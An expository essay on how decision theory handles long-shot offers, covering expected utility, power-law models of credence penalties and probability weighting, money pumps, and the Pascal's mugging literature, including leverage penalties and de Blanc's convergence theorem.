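# Linear, sublinear and superlinear weighting of long-shot offers: resisting manipulation without missing genuine opportunities

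## How an agent decides whether to accept a long-shot offer

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a charity) should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. One of its oldest problems is how to treat long shots, which offer a very small chance of a very large payoff. Lottery tickets, donations to speculative causes, insurance against rare disasters and the promises of strangers all have this form. An agent that accepts every long shot will lose its money to people who never meant to pay, but it will miss some worthwhile offers if it refuses them all.

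Suppose a stranger asks for $20 today and promises a fortune tomorrow. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the thought experiment of that name, gives an example in which the stranger promises 100 quadrillion dollars and the agent thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) chance that he will keep his word. That much money doesn't exist, so the dollars stand in for whatever the agent wants. The expected payoff is one quadrillionth of 100 quadrillion dollars, or $100, so an agent that decides by expected value hands over the $20 for an expected gain of $80. Most people would call that foolish, but it is hard to find the mistake in the reasoning without also ruling out offers the agent should accept.

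### Expected value and the two errors

The one-in-a-quadrillion figure is the agent's credence, its degree of belief that the stranger will pay, on a scale from zero to one. To get the expected value of a choice, the agent multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A fair coin toss that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails has an expected value of $3 minus $2, or $1, so an agent that maximizes expected value will play. Over many tosses its average winnings settle near $1 a toss, which is a standard defence of maximizing expected value. That defence helps very little with the stranger, because the agent would have to meet something like a quadrillion such strangers, and pay each of them $20, before it could expect one to deliver.

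An agent that goes by expected value accepts an offer when p·x is greater than c, where p is its credence, x is the promised payoff and c is the cost. It therefore accepts whenever its credence is above c/x, which is one in five quadrillion for the stranger's offer. The agent pays if its credence is one in a quadrillion but refuses if it is one in ten quadrillion, because the offer is then worth only $10. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell those two credences apart, yet the decision depends on which one the agent holds.

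The agent can err by paying for a false promise, which loses it c each time, or by refusing a true one, which forgoes a gain of x minus c. A genuine offer can still be unlikely to succeed. A $20 ticket with a true one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $10,000 is genuine because it is worth $100 on average, even though 99 buyers out of 100 lose their money. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a donor who can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The riskier option will probably save nobody, so a donor who turned down everything likely to fail would never choose it, even though it saves ten lives on average.

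A chance isn't negligible just because it is small. As *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out, people routinely prevent or insure against risks of about one in a million. Refusing a genuine offer is also harder to notice than accepting a false one, since an agent that loses $20 to a liar knows it by the next day, while an agent that turns away an honest stranger may never find out.

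### From money to utility

So far the agent has counted every dollar the same. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that this cannot be right in general. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* retells, is a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man does well to buy it for 9,000 and a pauper does not, although both face the same prizes at the same odds. The prizes must therefore count differently for the two men. A utility function, u(x), records how much a payoff of size x counts for a given agent, and expected utility is the same sum as before with utilities in place of payoffs:

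expected utility = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

The decision depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for sure, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now gives 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker leaves it. Similarly, two agents who both prefer more money to less can make different decisions about a long shot because their utilities rise at different rates.

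### Three places where the rule can bend

Expected utility theory has three parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022): a utility function, a probability function, and a norm for combining the two. An agent that wants to treat the stranger's offer differently can change any of the three.

It can change u(x), so that 100 quadrillion dollars counts for much less than 100 quadrillion times one dollar. (Some philosophers go further and put a ceiling on utility.)

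An agent can lower its credence in an offer as the promised sum grows. In the $20 example, the agent names its odds before it hears the sum, so the stranger can pick a sum large enough to make accepting look worthwhile at those odds. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the story, quoted in *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), the victim allows perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he would receive a promised 100 livres, and a much lower chance for a promise of 20,000. The credence penalty is the rate at which credence falls as the promise grows.

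The agent can also change how it combines utility with probability, so that a chance p counts as w(p). In ordinary expected utility theory, w(p) is simply p. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a more general theory in which w(p) can differ from p. Her full formula ranks all the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, but for an offer that pays either x or nothing (with a utility of zero for nothing), it reduces to w(p)·u(x). The agent compares this product, the weighted value of the offer, with the utility it would give up by accepting.

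An agent can change how its utility or credence varies with the size of the offered payoff and still maximize expected utility. If its probability weighting function w is nonlinear, it no longer does, which affects whether it is vulnerable to money pumps.

### A power-law model

A simple model lets all three bend at once. Let

p = k·x^(−a), u(x) = x^b, w(p) = p^g,

where k, a, b and g are positive constants. The constant k sets how trusting the agent is overall. A larger a means that credence falls faster as the promise grows, and a larger b means that utility rises faster. If g is below one, small chances get extra weight; if g is above one, they get less weight than their probability. Substituting the formula for p into w gives w(p) = k^g·x^(−ag), and multiplying by x^b gives

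weighted value = k^g·x^(b−ag).

The agent accepts when this weighted value is greater than c^b, the utility of the cost. The promise x appears only once, with exponent b−ag, so making the promise ten times larger multiplies the weighted value by 10^(b−ag). A larger promise therefore raises the weighted value if b−ag is positive, lowers it if b−ag is negative, and leaves it unchanged if b−ag is zero.

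In this example, three agents have linear utility and no probability weighting (b and g both equal 1). They differ only in a and in k, which is set so that each agent gives a promise of $10,000 one chance in 1,000 of coming true. The offer is then worth $10 to each agent, so each refuses to pay $20 for it. The table shows the credence and weighted value for other promises.

| Promise | a = 1/2 (exponent 1/2) | a = 1 (exponent 0) | a = 2 (exponent −1) |
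|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about 1 in 316; $3.16 | 1 in 100; $10 | 1 in 10; $100 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000; $10 | 1 in 1,000; $10 | 1 in 1,000; $10 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000; $100 | 1 in 100,000; $10 | 1 in 10 million; $0.10 |

When the exponent is above zero, a larger promise makes the offer more attractive. Raising the promise from $10,000 to $1,000,000 multiplies it by a hundred but divides the agent's credence by only ten, so the offer is now worth $100 and the agent pays. The agent would have paid for any promise above $40,000.

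When the exponent is zero, the offer is worth $10 to the agent whether the stranger promises a thousand dollars or a million, so the agent keeps refusing to pay $20. The decision depends on k, which is 10 here. If k were 30, the agent would pay $20 for any promise of more than $30, however absurd.

When the exponent is below zero, the agent values an offer less as the promised amount grows. It would pay ten cents for a promise of a million dollars but $20 for a promise of $1,000, because it thinks modest promises have a good chance of coming true. A stranger who understood this would keep his promises small.

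Agents with the same exponent can respond differently to evidence. For the agent who fell for the million, whose a is 1/2, the exponent drops to zero if b is set to 1/2, or if b is left alone and g is set to 2. Either change stops the stranger from winning by promising more. But if a reliable witness makes the stranger a hundred times more credible, k rises by a factor of a hundred (as long as credence stays well below one), and the weighted value rises by a factor of 100^g. That factor is a hundred for the agent with g = 1 and ten thousand for the agent with g = 2.

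With a steep credence penalty, an agent can refuse a true promise because the agent needs so much evidence to accept it. The agent with a = 2 would need evidence that raised its credence 200-fold before it paid $20 for a promised million, and 200-million-fold for a promised trillion. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* opens with an extreme case, in which a man on the street asks for five dollars in exchange for a googolplex's worth of good (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). The agent replies that the probability is about one in a googolplex and refuses. No witness or demonstration could raise the probability by nearly enough to change that decision, so the agent would refuse even if the man were honest.

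The exponent also applies to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble in which each doubling of the prize halves the chance of winning it, so a = 1 and the exponent is b−g. Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that the game has a finite value for such an agent only if b is less than g. Most of the estimates he collected for real people don't meet that condition.

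The model has limits. Credence cannot exceed one, so the formula for p breaks down when the promise is small. Blavatskyy uses p^g only to approximate, for tiny chances, the curves that psychologists fit to people's choices. And x^b has no ceiling, so the model cannot represent an agent with bounded utility. Credence may also fall more slowly than the model assumes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, worried about an agent that bases its credence in a claim on the length of the claim's shortest description, because a few symbols of mathematical notation can name a number far too large to write out. For such promises, credence would hardly fall while the payoff grew enormously, which amounts to a value of a very close to zero.

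### What "superlinear" means for each function

Sublinear, linear and superlinear describe how fast one quantity changes compared with another. Utility is sublinear (concave) if it grows more slowly than the payoff, linear if it grows in proportion, and superlinear (convex) if it grows faster. A credence penalty is sublinear if credence falls more slowly than the promised payoff grows, linear if it falls in proportion, and superlinear if it falls faster; *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* draws the same distinctions. It matters which quantity is meant, because superlinear utility makes an agent easier to tempt with a large promise, while a superlinear credence penalty makes it harder.

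| | Utility | Credence penalty | Probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent below 1 | sublinear: harder to tempt | sublinear: easier to tempt | small chances get extra weight: easier to tempt |
| Exponent equal to 1 | linear | linear | each chance counts at its probability |
| Exponent above 1 | superlinear: easier to tempt | superlinear: harder to tempt | small chances get less weight: harder to tempt |

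The word "convex" can mislead in the same way. An expected utility maximizer with a convex utility function seeks risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while an agent with a convex weighting function in Buchak's theory avoids it. It is safer to say whether w gives small chances more or less weight than their probability than to call it convex.

### Deception and money pumps

The stranger who asks for $20 deceives the agent, who loses money because only the stranger knows that he will not pay. An agent who falls for this need not be irrational. Gustafsson makes the general point in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an exploiter who knows more than a perfectly rational agent can still take advantage of that agent.

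A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain, even when nothing is hidden from it. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a newly hired academic has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Because of the prestige, she prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 is a lot of money. Her preferences run in a circle, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap to a post she prefers. She swaps the full professorship for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and then the associate post for the full professorship. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

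One reply is that she could look ahead. If she sees that taking the associate post would lead her to pay once more for the full professorship, she can stop after the first trade and keep the assistant post. Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers so that looking ahead leads her to pay. Suppose the dean announces the whole plan at the start. She can pay $20 now to settle the matter with the full professorship. If she declines, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she declines that too, for the assistant post. She could keep the full professorship for free by declining every offer, but she knows she would take the assistant post at the last step. So at the middle step she would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one. Her opening choice is therefore between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she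 pays.

Some philosophers doubt that money-pump stories prove anything about rationality, and *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that they fail. Deception and money pumps are still worth distinguishing. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls the mugging itself a "money pump." This use is looser than Gustafsson's definition, because the agent who hands over $20 does have some chance of a fortune, however small.

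A lower k or a higher a protects an agent from liars but would do nothing for the academic, who rightly believes everything the dean tells her. Gustafsson argues that agents who maximize expected utility and use foresight escape money pumps, even when the trades go on forever. If so, such an agent can have almost any utility function and any credence penalty and be safe from the dean, while still giving $20 to every stranger who asks. Changing w carries a greater risk of being pumped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most widely discussed worry about theories like Buchak's is that the agent's later choices may conflict with its earlier plans, which a clever trader can try to exploit for money.

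### What protection might cost

*Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a more extreme version of the charity example. One charity saves a single life for certain. Another has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, which again comes to ten lives on average, so a donor who maximizes expected lives saved must choose it and let the one person die. Such a donor is reckless (many philosophers say "fanatical"), meaning that for any sure payoff and any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the donor take the chance.

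A credence penalty makes an agent doubt large promises, but it does not prevent recklessness when someone the agent trusts certifies the odds. Choosing smaller values of b or larger values of g does not prevent it either, because for any fixed p the weighted value p^g·x^b still grows without limit as x does, so the agent only requires a bigger prize before it accepts. Eliminating recklessness takes a more drastic change, such as putting a ceiling on utility or treating some chances as zero.

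Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A timid theory sometimes permits an agent to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows an agent to rank one prospect above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third, as the academic did with her contracts. It remains an open question whether, in practice, any one choice of utility, weighting and credence penalty would let an agent turn down both the lying stranger and the dean and still accept genuine offers.

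## Pascal's mugging: raising the promise until the agent says yes

The stranger who wants $20 is one form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment named after Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager on the existence of God. The wager offers an infinite reward, and a sceptic can blame its odd conclusion on the infinity. The mugger offers only finite rewards, but he raises his promise until the agent accepts.

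### Yudkowsky's version and Bostrom's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, described the first mugging in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. Somebody demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

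Yudkowsky was asking how to design an AI. A person would dismiss the threat as ridiculous, but a program that maximizes expected utility acts on the result of its calculation, however silly, unless a programmer adds a step for rejecting it. He had in mind an AI whose credences come from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Before it has any evidence, such an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

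Some enormous numbers have very short programs, however, so this penalty is less severe than it sounds. If one more arrow adds ten bits, going from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 divides the credence by 1,024 but multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large for ordinary notation. The rest of the story (the simulation, the wizard, his line to the world outside) takes many bits to specify, but that lowers the credence only once, whatever number the mugger then names.

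*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) estimates how large the promise must be for the mugging to work. If the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, the agent can answer that his story takes more than 332 bits to specify. The agent's credence in the story is then below 10^(−100), and the expected number of lives saved is below one. For a googolplex, the same answer would require a story about a googol bits long, which is far more bits than the about 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes.

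Nick Bostrom's version uses much smaller numbers. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with double the money, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses each time. But the mugger has heard that Pascal values days of happy life linearly and without limit. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of such days, and asks Pascal how likely he is to have these powers and use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10^16 days would break even. The mugger promises 10^18, and Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected surplus of 99 days.

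Yudkowsky says that he would give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in 10^18. Bostrom's Pascal can't do that, because he has already named his odds. Baumann compares Pascal's position to going first in a game where two players each name a number and the higher number wins. The credence Pascal names doesn't depend on the size of the promise, although a few minutes earlier he had said that a repayment of 20,000 livres was much less likely than one of 100. Baumann points out that the mugger never objects to that earlier reasoning. If Pascal may lower his credence for larger sums, he may do the same for larger numbers of happy days, and he can decline to give any odds until he has heard the number.

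### How fast credence has to fall

Lowering the credence as the promise grows helps only if the credence falls fast enough. Suppose Pascal follows the power-law model, with linear utility and no probability weighting, and gives the mugger one chance in a billion of delivering a single happy day. A promise of x days is then worth 10^(−9)·x^(1−a) days to him. If a is below one, the mugger gets the wallet by promising more than 10^(9/(1−a)) days.

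| Exponent a | Promise that wins the wallet |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | more than 10^9 days |
| 0.5 | more than 10^18 days |
| 0.9 | more than 10^90 days |
| 0.99 | more than 10^900 days |
| 1 or above | none |

All of these numbers are far below a googolplex and take a few keystrokes to write, so the mugger can always overcome a sublinear penalty by writing a longer exponent.

A penalty that grows linearly with the promise stops the mugger. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and its Pascal proposes a credence of 1/(10^6·(x + 1,000)) for a promise of x days. A promise of one day gets a credence of about one in a billion. Weighted by its credence, a promise of 1,000 days is worth half a millionth of a day to Pascal, and no promise, however large, is worth a full millionth, which is far below the mugger's price.

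Later in the dialogue, Pascal replaces x with 2^x, which makes the penalty superlinear. Under that formula, the most attractive promise the mugger can make is eight days, and a promise of 100 days is worth less than 10^(−34) of a day.

The linear and superlinear penalties both defeat escalation, but that isn't a reason to believe that probabilities really fall that steeply. A liar can say "a trillion" as easily as "a million". *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends the linear penalty by arguing that the alternatives reward people for splitting requests up or bundling them together. The best-known argument for the linear penalty, however, is about how many people can be in a position to help.

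### Few people can decide the fate of many

The encyclopedia article *Pascal's Mugging* traces this argument to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's original essay. If the fate of X people rests on one person's choice, a person picked at random from that world has at most about a 1/X chance of being the one who decides. An agent that knows nothing yet about its own place in the world should therefore start with a credence of about 1/X that X people depend on it.

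In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and loosens the bound a little. If up to ten people can share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten decisions can settle any one person's fate, the chance is at most 100/X. Multiplying that chance by the X lives at stake gives an expected value of at most 100 lives, whatever X is. This is a linear penalty again, but now its justification doesn't depend on the mugging case.

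The argument counts people, so it fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. One could perhaps count days instead, since if the mugger is telling the truth, this evening is one of more than 10^18 in Pascal's life and a strangely decisive one. With a promise of money, or of a single pleasure of unheard-of intensity, there is nothing to count.

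Yudkowsky checks that the leverage penalty doesn't make ordinary facts too improbable to believe. Suppose the galaxies within reach could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and whether they do depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth so far. The prior probability of being one of those people is then about 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes deliver roughly a megabit per second. Looking around the room is enough, because very few beings in such a universe would see a room on early Earth. An agent with a leverage penalty can therefore believe that it influences an astronomically large future, as long as the numbers involved are comparable to 10^80.

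### The hole in the sky

The trouble starts with larger numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers a googolplex's worth of good for five dollars, and the agent puts the probability at one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, people in the next street start screaming, and the mugger's image appears in the gap, sitting at a console with a green button. The agent still refuses, because it would need more than three googol bits of evidence to raise a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds.

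No human can take in that much evidence. Yudkowsky assumes a person receives a megabit a second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance that any given bit is wrong, and concludes that the evidence could never favour a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26) to one. (Multiplying out his figures gives far less, about 10^(4×10^16).) Even the far-fetched explanation that the agent's neurons rearranged themselves by chance and faked the scene is more probable than one in a googolplex. The agent can come to believe that the mugger has immense power, but not that he will keep this promise, even if he will.

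The same penalty would also interfere with science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people, unless humanity destroyed itself first. People on Earth would then have influence over a googolplex lives, so a colleague who applies the penalty would have to reject the equations no matter what any experiment showed.

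Whether the agent also refuses to pay depends on how steep the penalty is. Let L be the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the mugger is honest than if he is not. Under a linear penalty, the credence starts at k/x and the evidence raises it to about L·k/x, so the offer is now worth L·k, which does not depend on x. In a case Yudkowsky works through, L is a billion and k is one, so the agent values the offer at a billion lives. It hands over the five dollars while remaining as certain that the mugger is lying as it has ever been of anything. Under a superlinear penalty with a = 2, the evidence raises the weighted value only to L·k/x. If x is a googolplex, no attainable L makes any difference, and the agent turns down an honest mugger even after he has opened the sky as evidence. Both penalties keep the agent from believing true claims about very large stakes,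 but the superlinear one also makes it reject genuine offers.

Yudkowsky finds the agent who pays without believing "a bit suspicious". He would pay and also conclude that his prior had been wrong. He defends the inconsistency by pointing to limited computing power. Somebody who hasn't seen the proof of a theorem may reasonably give the theorem a probability of 50%, and then 90% once a friend points out the key step, although it followed from the axioms all along. Similarly, if he saw strong evidence for something he had called impossible, he would recheck the reasoning behind his prior. He would do this only for evidence he had actually seen, so he keeps his five dollars when the mugger merely asks him to imagine the hole in the sky.

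Probably no one holds credences like these. Suppose that, while the sky is still open, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, some unrelated and unlikely claim is also true. A third party then offers generous odds on that claim. Most people would think they had learned something and might place a small bet. Someone whose credence in the mugger was still a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3 would have no reason to bet.

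Refusing to count imagined evidence also has a problem. Suppose an agent would give the mugger one chance in 1,000 of telling the truth after seeing the hole, and gives the hole one chance in 10^12 of appearing. Multiplying these shows that the agent already gives him at least one chance in 10^15, which is far too high for an agent with linear utility to turn down 3↑↑↑3 lives. Limited computing power is a weak excuse, because the agent has just done the computation. Critics who make this argument conclude that people refuse the mugger because their utility is bounded, whatever they say about probabilities.

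Hanson's argument also depends on the agent asking which person it happens to be. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, and a powerful being who looks like an ordinary beggar will approach exactly one of them and kill all the others if that one refuses to pay. An agent that chooses a policy in advance for all its copies knows that, if this hypothesis is true, one of them will meet the beggar. The penalty doesn't apply because the meeting is no longer an unlikely coincidence. The hypothesis is still wildly improbable, but nothing lowers its probability to one in 3↑↑↑3, and under linear utility the best policy is to pay. The penalty may also be impossible to define in some universes. A participant in the discussion around *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* suggests that if the universe is infinite and the same everywhere, there may be no natural way to divide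 one unit of probability among its inhabitants.

Another defence of refusing relies on how the agent's policy affects other people's behaviour, not on the penalty. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money to robbers with guns. Similarly, an agent that pays people for claiming large numbers encourages others to claim them, so it should ignore the size of a claim when the only support for it is that somebody made it. The same agent pays after the sky opens, because the display must have cost the mugger more than five dollars. He therefore no longer stands to gain by lying, and paying him doesn't encourage ordinary liars.

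This policy gives sensible answers both before and after the hole appears in the sky, and it still lets the agent care ten times as much about 20,000 birds as about 2,000 when somebody can check the count. Yudkowsky objects that encouraging liars does its harm in the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs everything in the ordinary world. A defender of the policy can reply that the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of everyone who reasons the same way, including people in the other simulated worlds and perhaps the simulators themselves. The stakes are then enormous on both sides, and nobody knows how they compare.

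### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that takes every hypothesis seriously must also reckon with all the muggers who never speak to it. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved what happens when it adds them up. His agent faces an unknown environment, which he represents as a function: the agent puts in a whole number and gets another one back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k. He assumes that

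- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far;
- there is a computable floor under these probabilities, meaning a procedure that takes any program and returns a positive number which the probability of that program's function never falls below;
- the agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute size is never less than that of some unbounded computable function.

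Under these assumptions, the expected utility of k is undefined because the sum that defines it does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has well-defined expected utilities for such an agent only if the function is bounded.

The proof resembles a known result about busy beaver numbers, which measure how large an output short programs can produce. With all programs numbered in a list, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on input k. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, somebody could write a program that computes its own position p and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F was larger. So B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.

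De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis that matches everything the agent has observed. On new inputs, the hypothesis returns an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the number the program produced. The program that produces B(j) therefore becomes a hypothesis with a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. Its probability has a computable floor, so the reciprocal of that floor is also computable, and B(j) exceeds it for infinitely many j. In each of those cases, the probability times the utility is at least one in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

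An agent in this position can't say whether paying the mugger is better or worse than refusing, because neither option has an expected utility. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act many times and choose between whole policies. If utility is unbounded only from above, a policy's expected utility may be infinite instead of undefined, which is no more useful for choosing.

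With unbounded utility, a linear penalty alone doesn't keep expected utility finite. If every hypothesis about saving x lives gets a probability of 1/x, each contributes one expected life, and infinitely many of these add up to infinity. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky proposes multiplying the leverage penalty by the complexity penalty, which gives a probability of about 2^(−K)/x. Each hypothesis then contributes 2^(−K) expected lives, and with a suitable encoding of programs, these contributions sum to at most one. Without the extra factor, the agent would also value any promise the mugger made at one expected life and would willingly pay him five dollars for it.

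The combined penalty gives every hypothesis a positive probability, so it can only escape the theorem by having no computable floor. Calculating a floor for a program would require knowing how much utility it leads to, and so whether it ever produces an output, which no general procedure can determine. A contributor to the online discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* calls the demand for a floor a "weird constraint" for much the same reason. The counterexample discussed there fails because it includes only selected hypotheses, while the theorem requires all the computable ones that fit the data. Without a computable floor, some probabilities must fall faster than any program can track. This is consistent, but it also means that no evidence could convince the agent of some true hypotheses, as happened in the alley.

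The LessWrong entry on *Pascal's Mugging* warns against taking the theorem as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent, since it can equally be taken as an argument against Solomonoff's prior. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. It could have a utility function that no program can compute, such as one equal to the complexity of everything it perceives, which is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. It could also care about things other than its own perceptions. De Blanc thinks his assumption that it doesn't may be his most questionable, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them. The agent does not perceive Yudkowsky's simulated victims, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. De Blanc says the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

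Even if every expected utility is finite, there may be no best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff induction, and requires its utility function to be continuous so that it has an optimal policy. Without continuity, the agent may face an action that is worth taking eventually but is always better to delay by one more step.

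### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan don't think a penalty is enough to protect Pascal. In their dialogue, the mugger gets around the reciprocal function by introducing his Boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise n days with probability 1/2^n, which put his expected gain, summed over all n, at around a billionth of a day. Including the colleagues' promises multiplies the nth term of that sum by 2^n, so the terms approach a millionth instead of zero and the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the Boss's story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but the expected gain is still infinite after he discounts it by that constant.

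Pascal's function penalized each promise separately, although the stakes depended on the total. A linear penalty on the total would have protected him from the mugger. His 2^x formula has nearly that effect, but the mugger calls it ad hoc because Pascal's only reason for using it is to keep his wallet. Hanson's argument might have given him a better reason.

In the dialogue, a stranger rescues Pascal by adapting an old objection to Pascal's wager, that many gods with conflicting demands are possible. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger mentioned one remote possibility that favors paying and left out the counterparts that favor refusing. According to Hiller and Hasan, each bizarre reward for paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable one for refusing, so Pascal can cancel them all and consider only what remains,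 the loss of his wallet.

An agent that reasons in this way still counts small chances, so it can keep buying insurance and taking genuine long shots. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a slightly smaller chance of making it better. The two don't cancel, so the driver should count the difference. If the mugger is about to knock Pascal out, the chance that he does so in any given quadrillionth of a second is minute, but stepping back lowers all of these chances together, so Pascal still has reason to step back.

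Cancelling works only if the reward for refusing is almost exactly as likely as the reward for paying. In Bostrom's case, a credence of 10^(−16) in 10^18 days is worth 100 days before any cancelling. If the reward for refusing is 1% less likely than the reward for paying, one day is left over, which is the value of the wallet. For a promise of 10^30 days, the two probabilities must agree to one part in 10^14. Yudkowsky rejects cancelling for this reason. The mugger said that he would save people, not that he would kill them, and those words can't be equally likely on both hypotheses to as many decimal places as the stakes require.

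Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to give either set of possibilities the greater total, and that if he did have one, perhaps he ought to pay. They also argue that the mugger's claim counts against him, since a being with such powers probably wouldn't bother taking a wallet. That is plausible, and it gives Pascal a reason to refuse in this case. But if the argument favours refusing only slightly, his decision still depends on a tiny difference between tiny probabilities, and a slightly better argument for paying would reverse it. De Blanc's theorem adds a difficulty when there are infinitely many possibilities on each side and their sums don't converge. One can then pair them off in more than one way, and different pairings can favour different choices.

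### Planning for one's own mistakes

Pascal might also doubt his own calculations. In Bostrom's story, the offer is good if the mugger's chance of being honest is 10^(−16) and bad if it is 10^(−19), and nobody can judge such probabilities reliably. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) imagines that Pascal has just lost his wallet when his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people with unbounded utility functions. Arnauld persuades him to decide in advance how to treat the next mugger, allowing for the errors he is likely to make when they meet.

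Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger. Given how they look, the first kind has a 10^(−16) chance of being honest and the second a 10^(−20) chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10^(−17). The mugger asks for his estimate and offers 1.5 times what would break even. If Pascal guesses the higher figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average chance, that is worth 0.75 of a day, less than the one day Pascal would give up, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth more than 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

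Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. But a mugger who hears the average will base his offer on it, and Pascal will accept every time.

In Arnauld's second model, Pascal has some skill at judging people. The true chances are spread around 10^(−16) with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three. By Russell's figures, Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^(−12) by 225, so he would turn down an offer that looks worth 100 times its price, but not one that looks worth 1,000 times. This correction may be in the wrong direction. Given an estimate of 10^(−12), the median true chance in the model is near 10^(−14.8), but a few much higher possibilities pull the average up to about 10^(−11.6), slightly above the estimate. An expected-utility maximizer goes by the average, so on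 these assumptions Pascal may get no protection.

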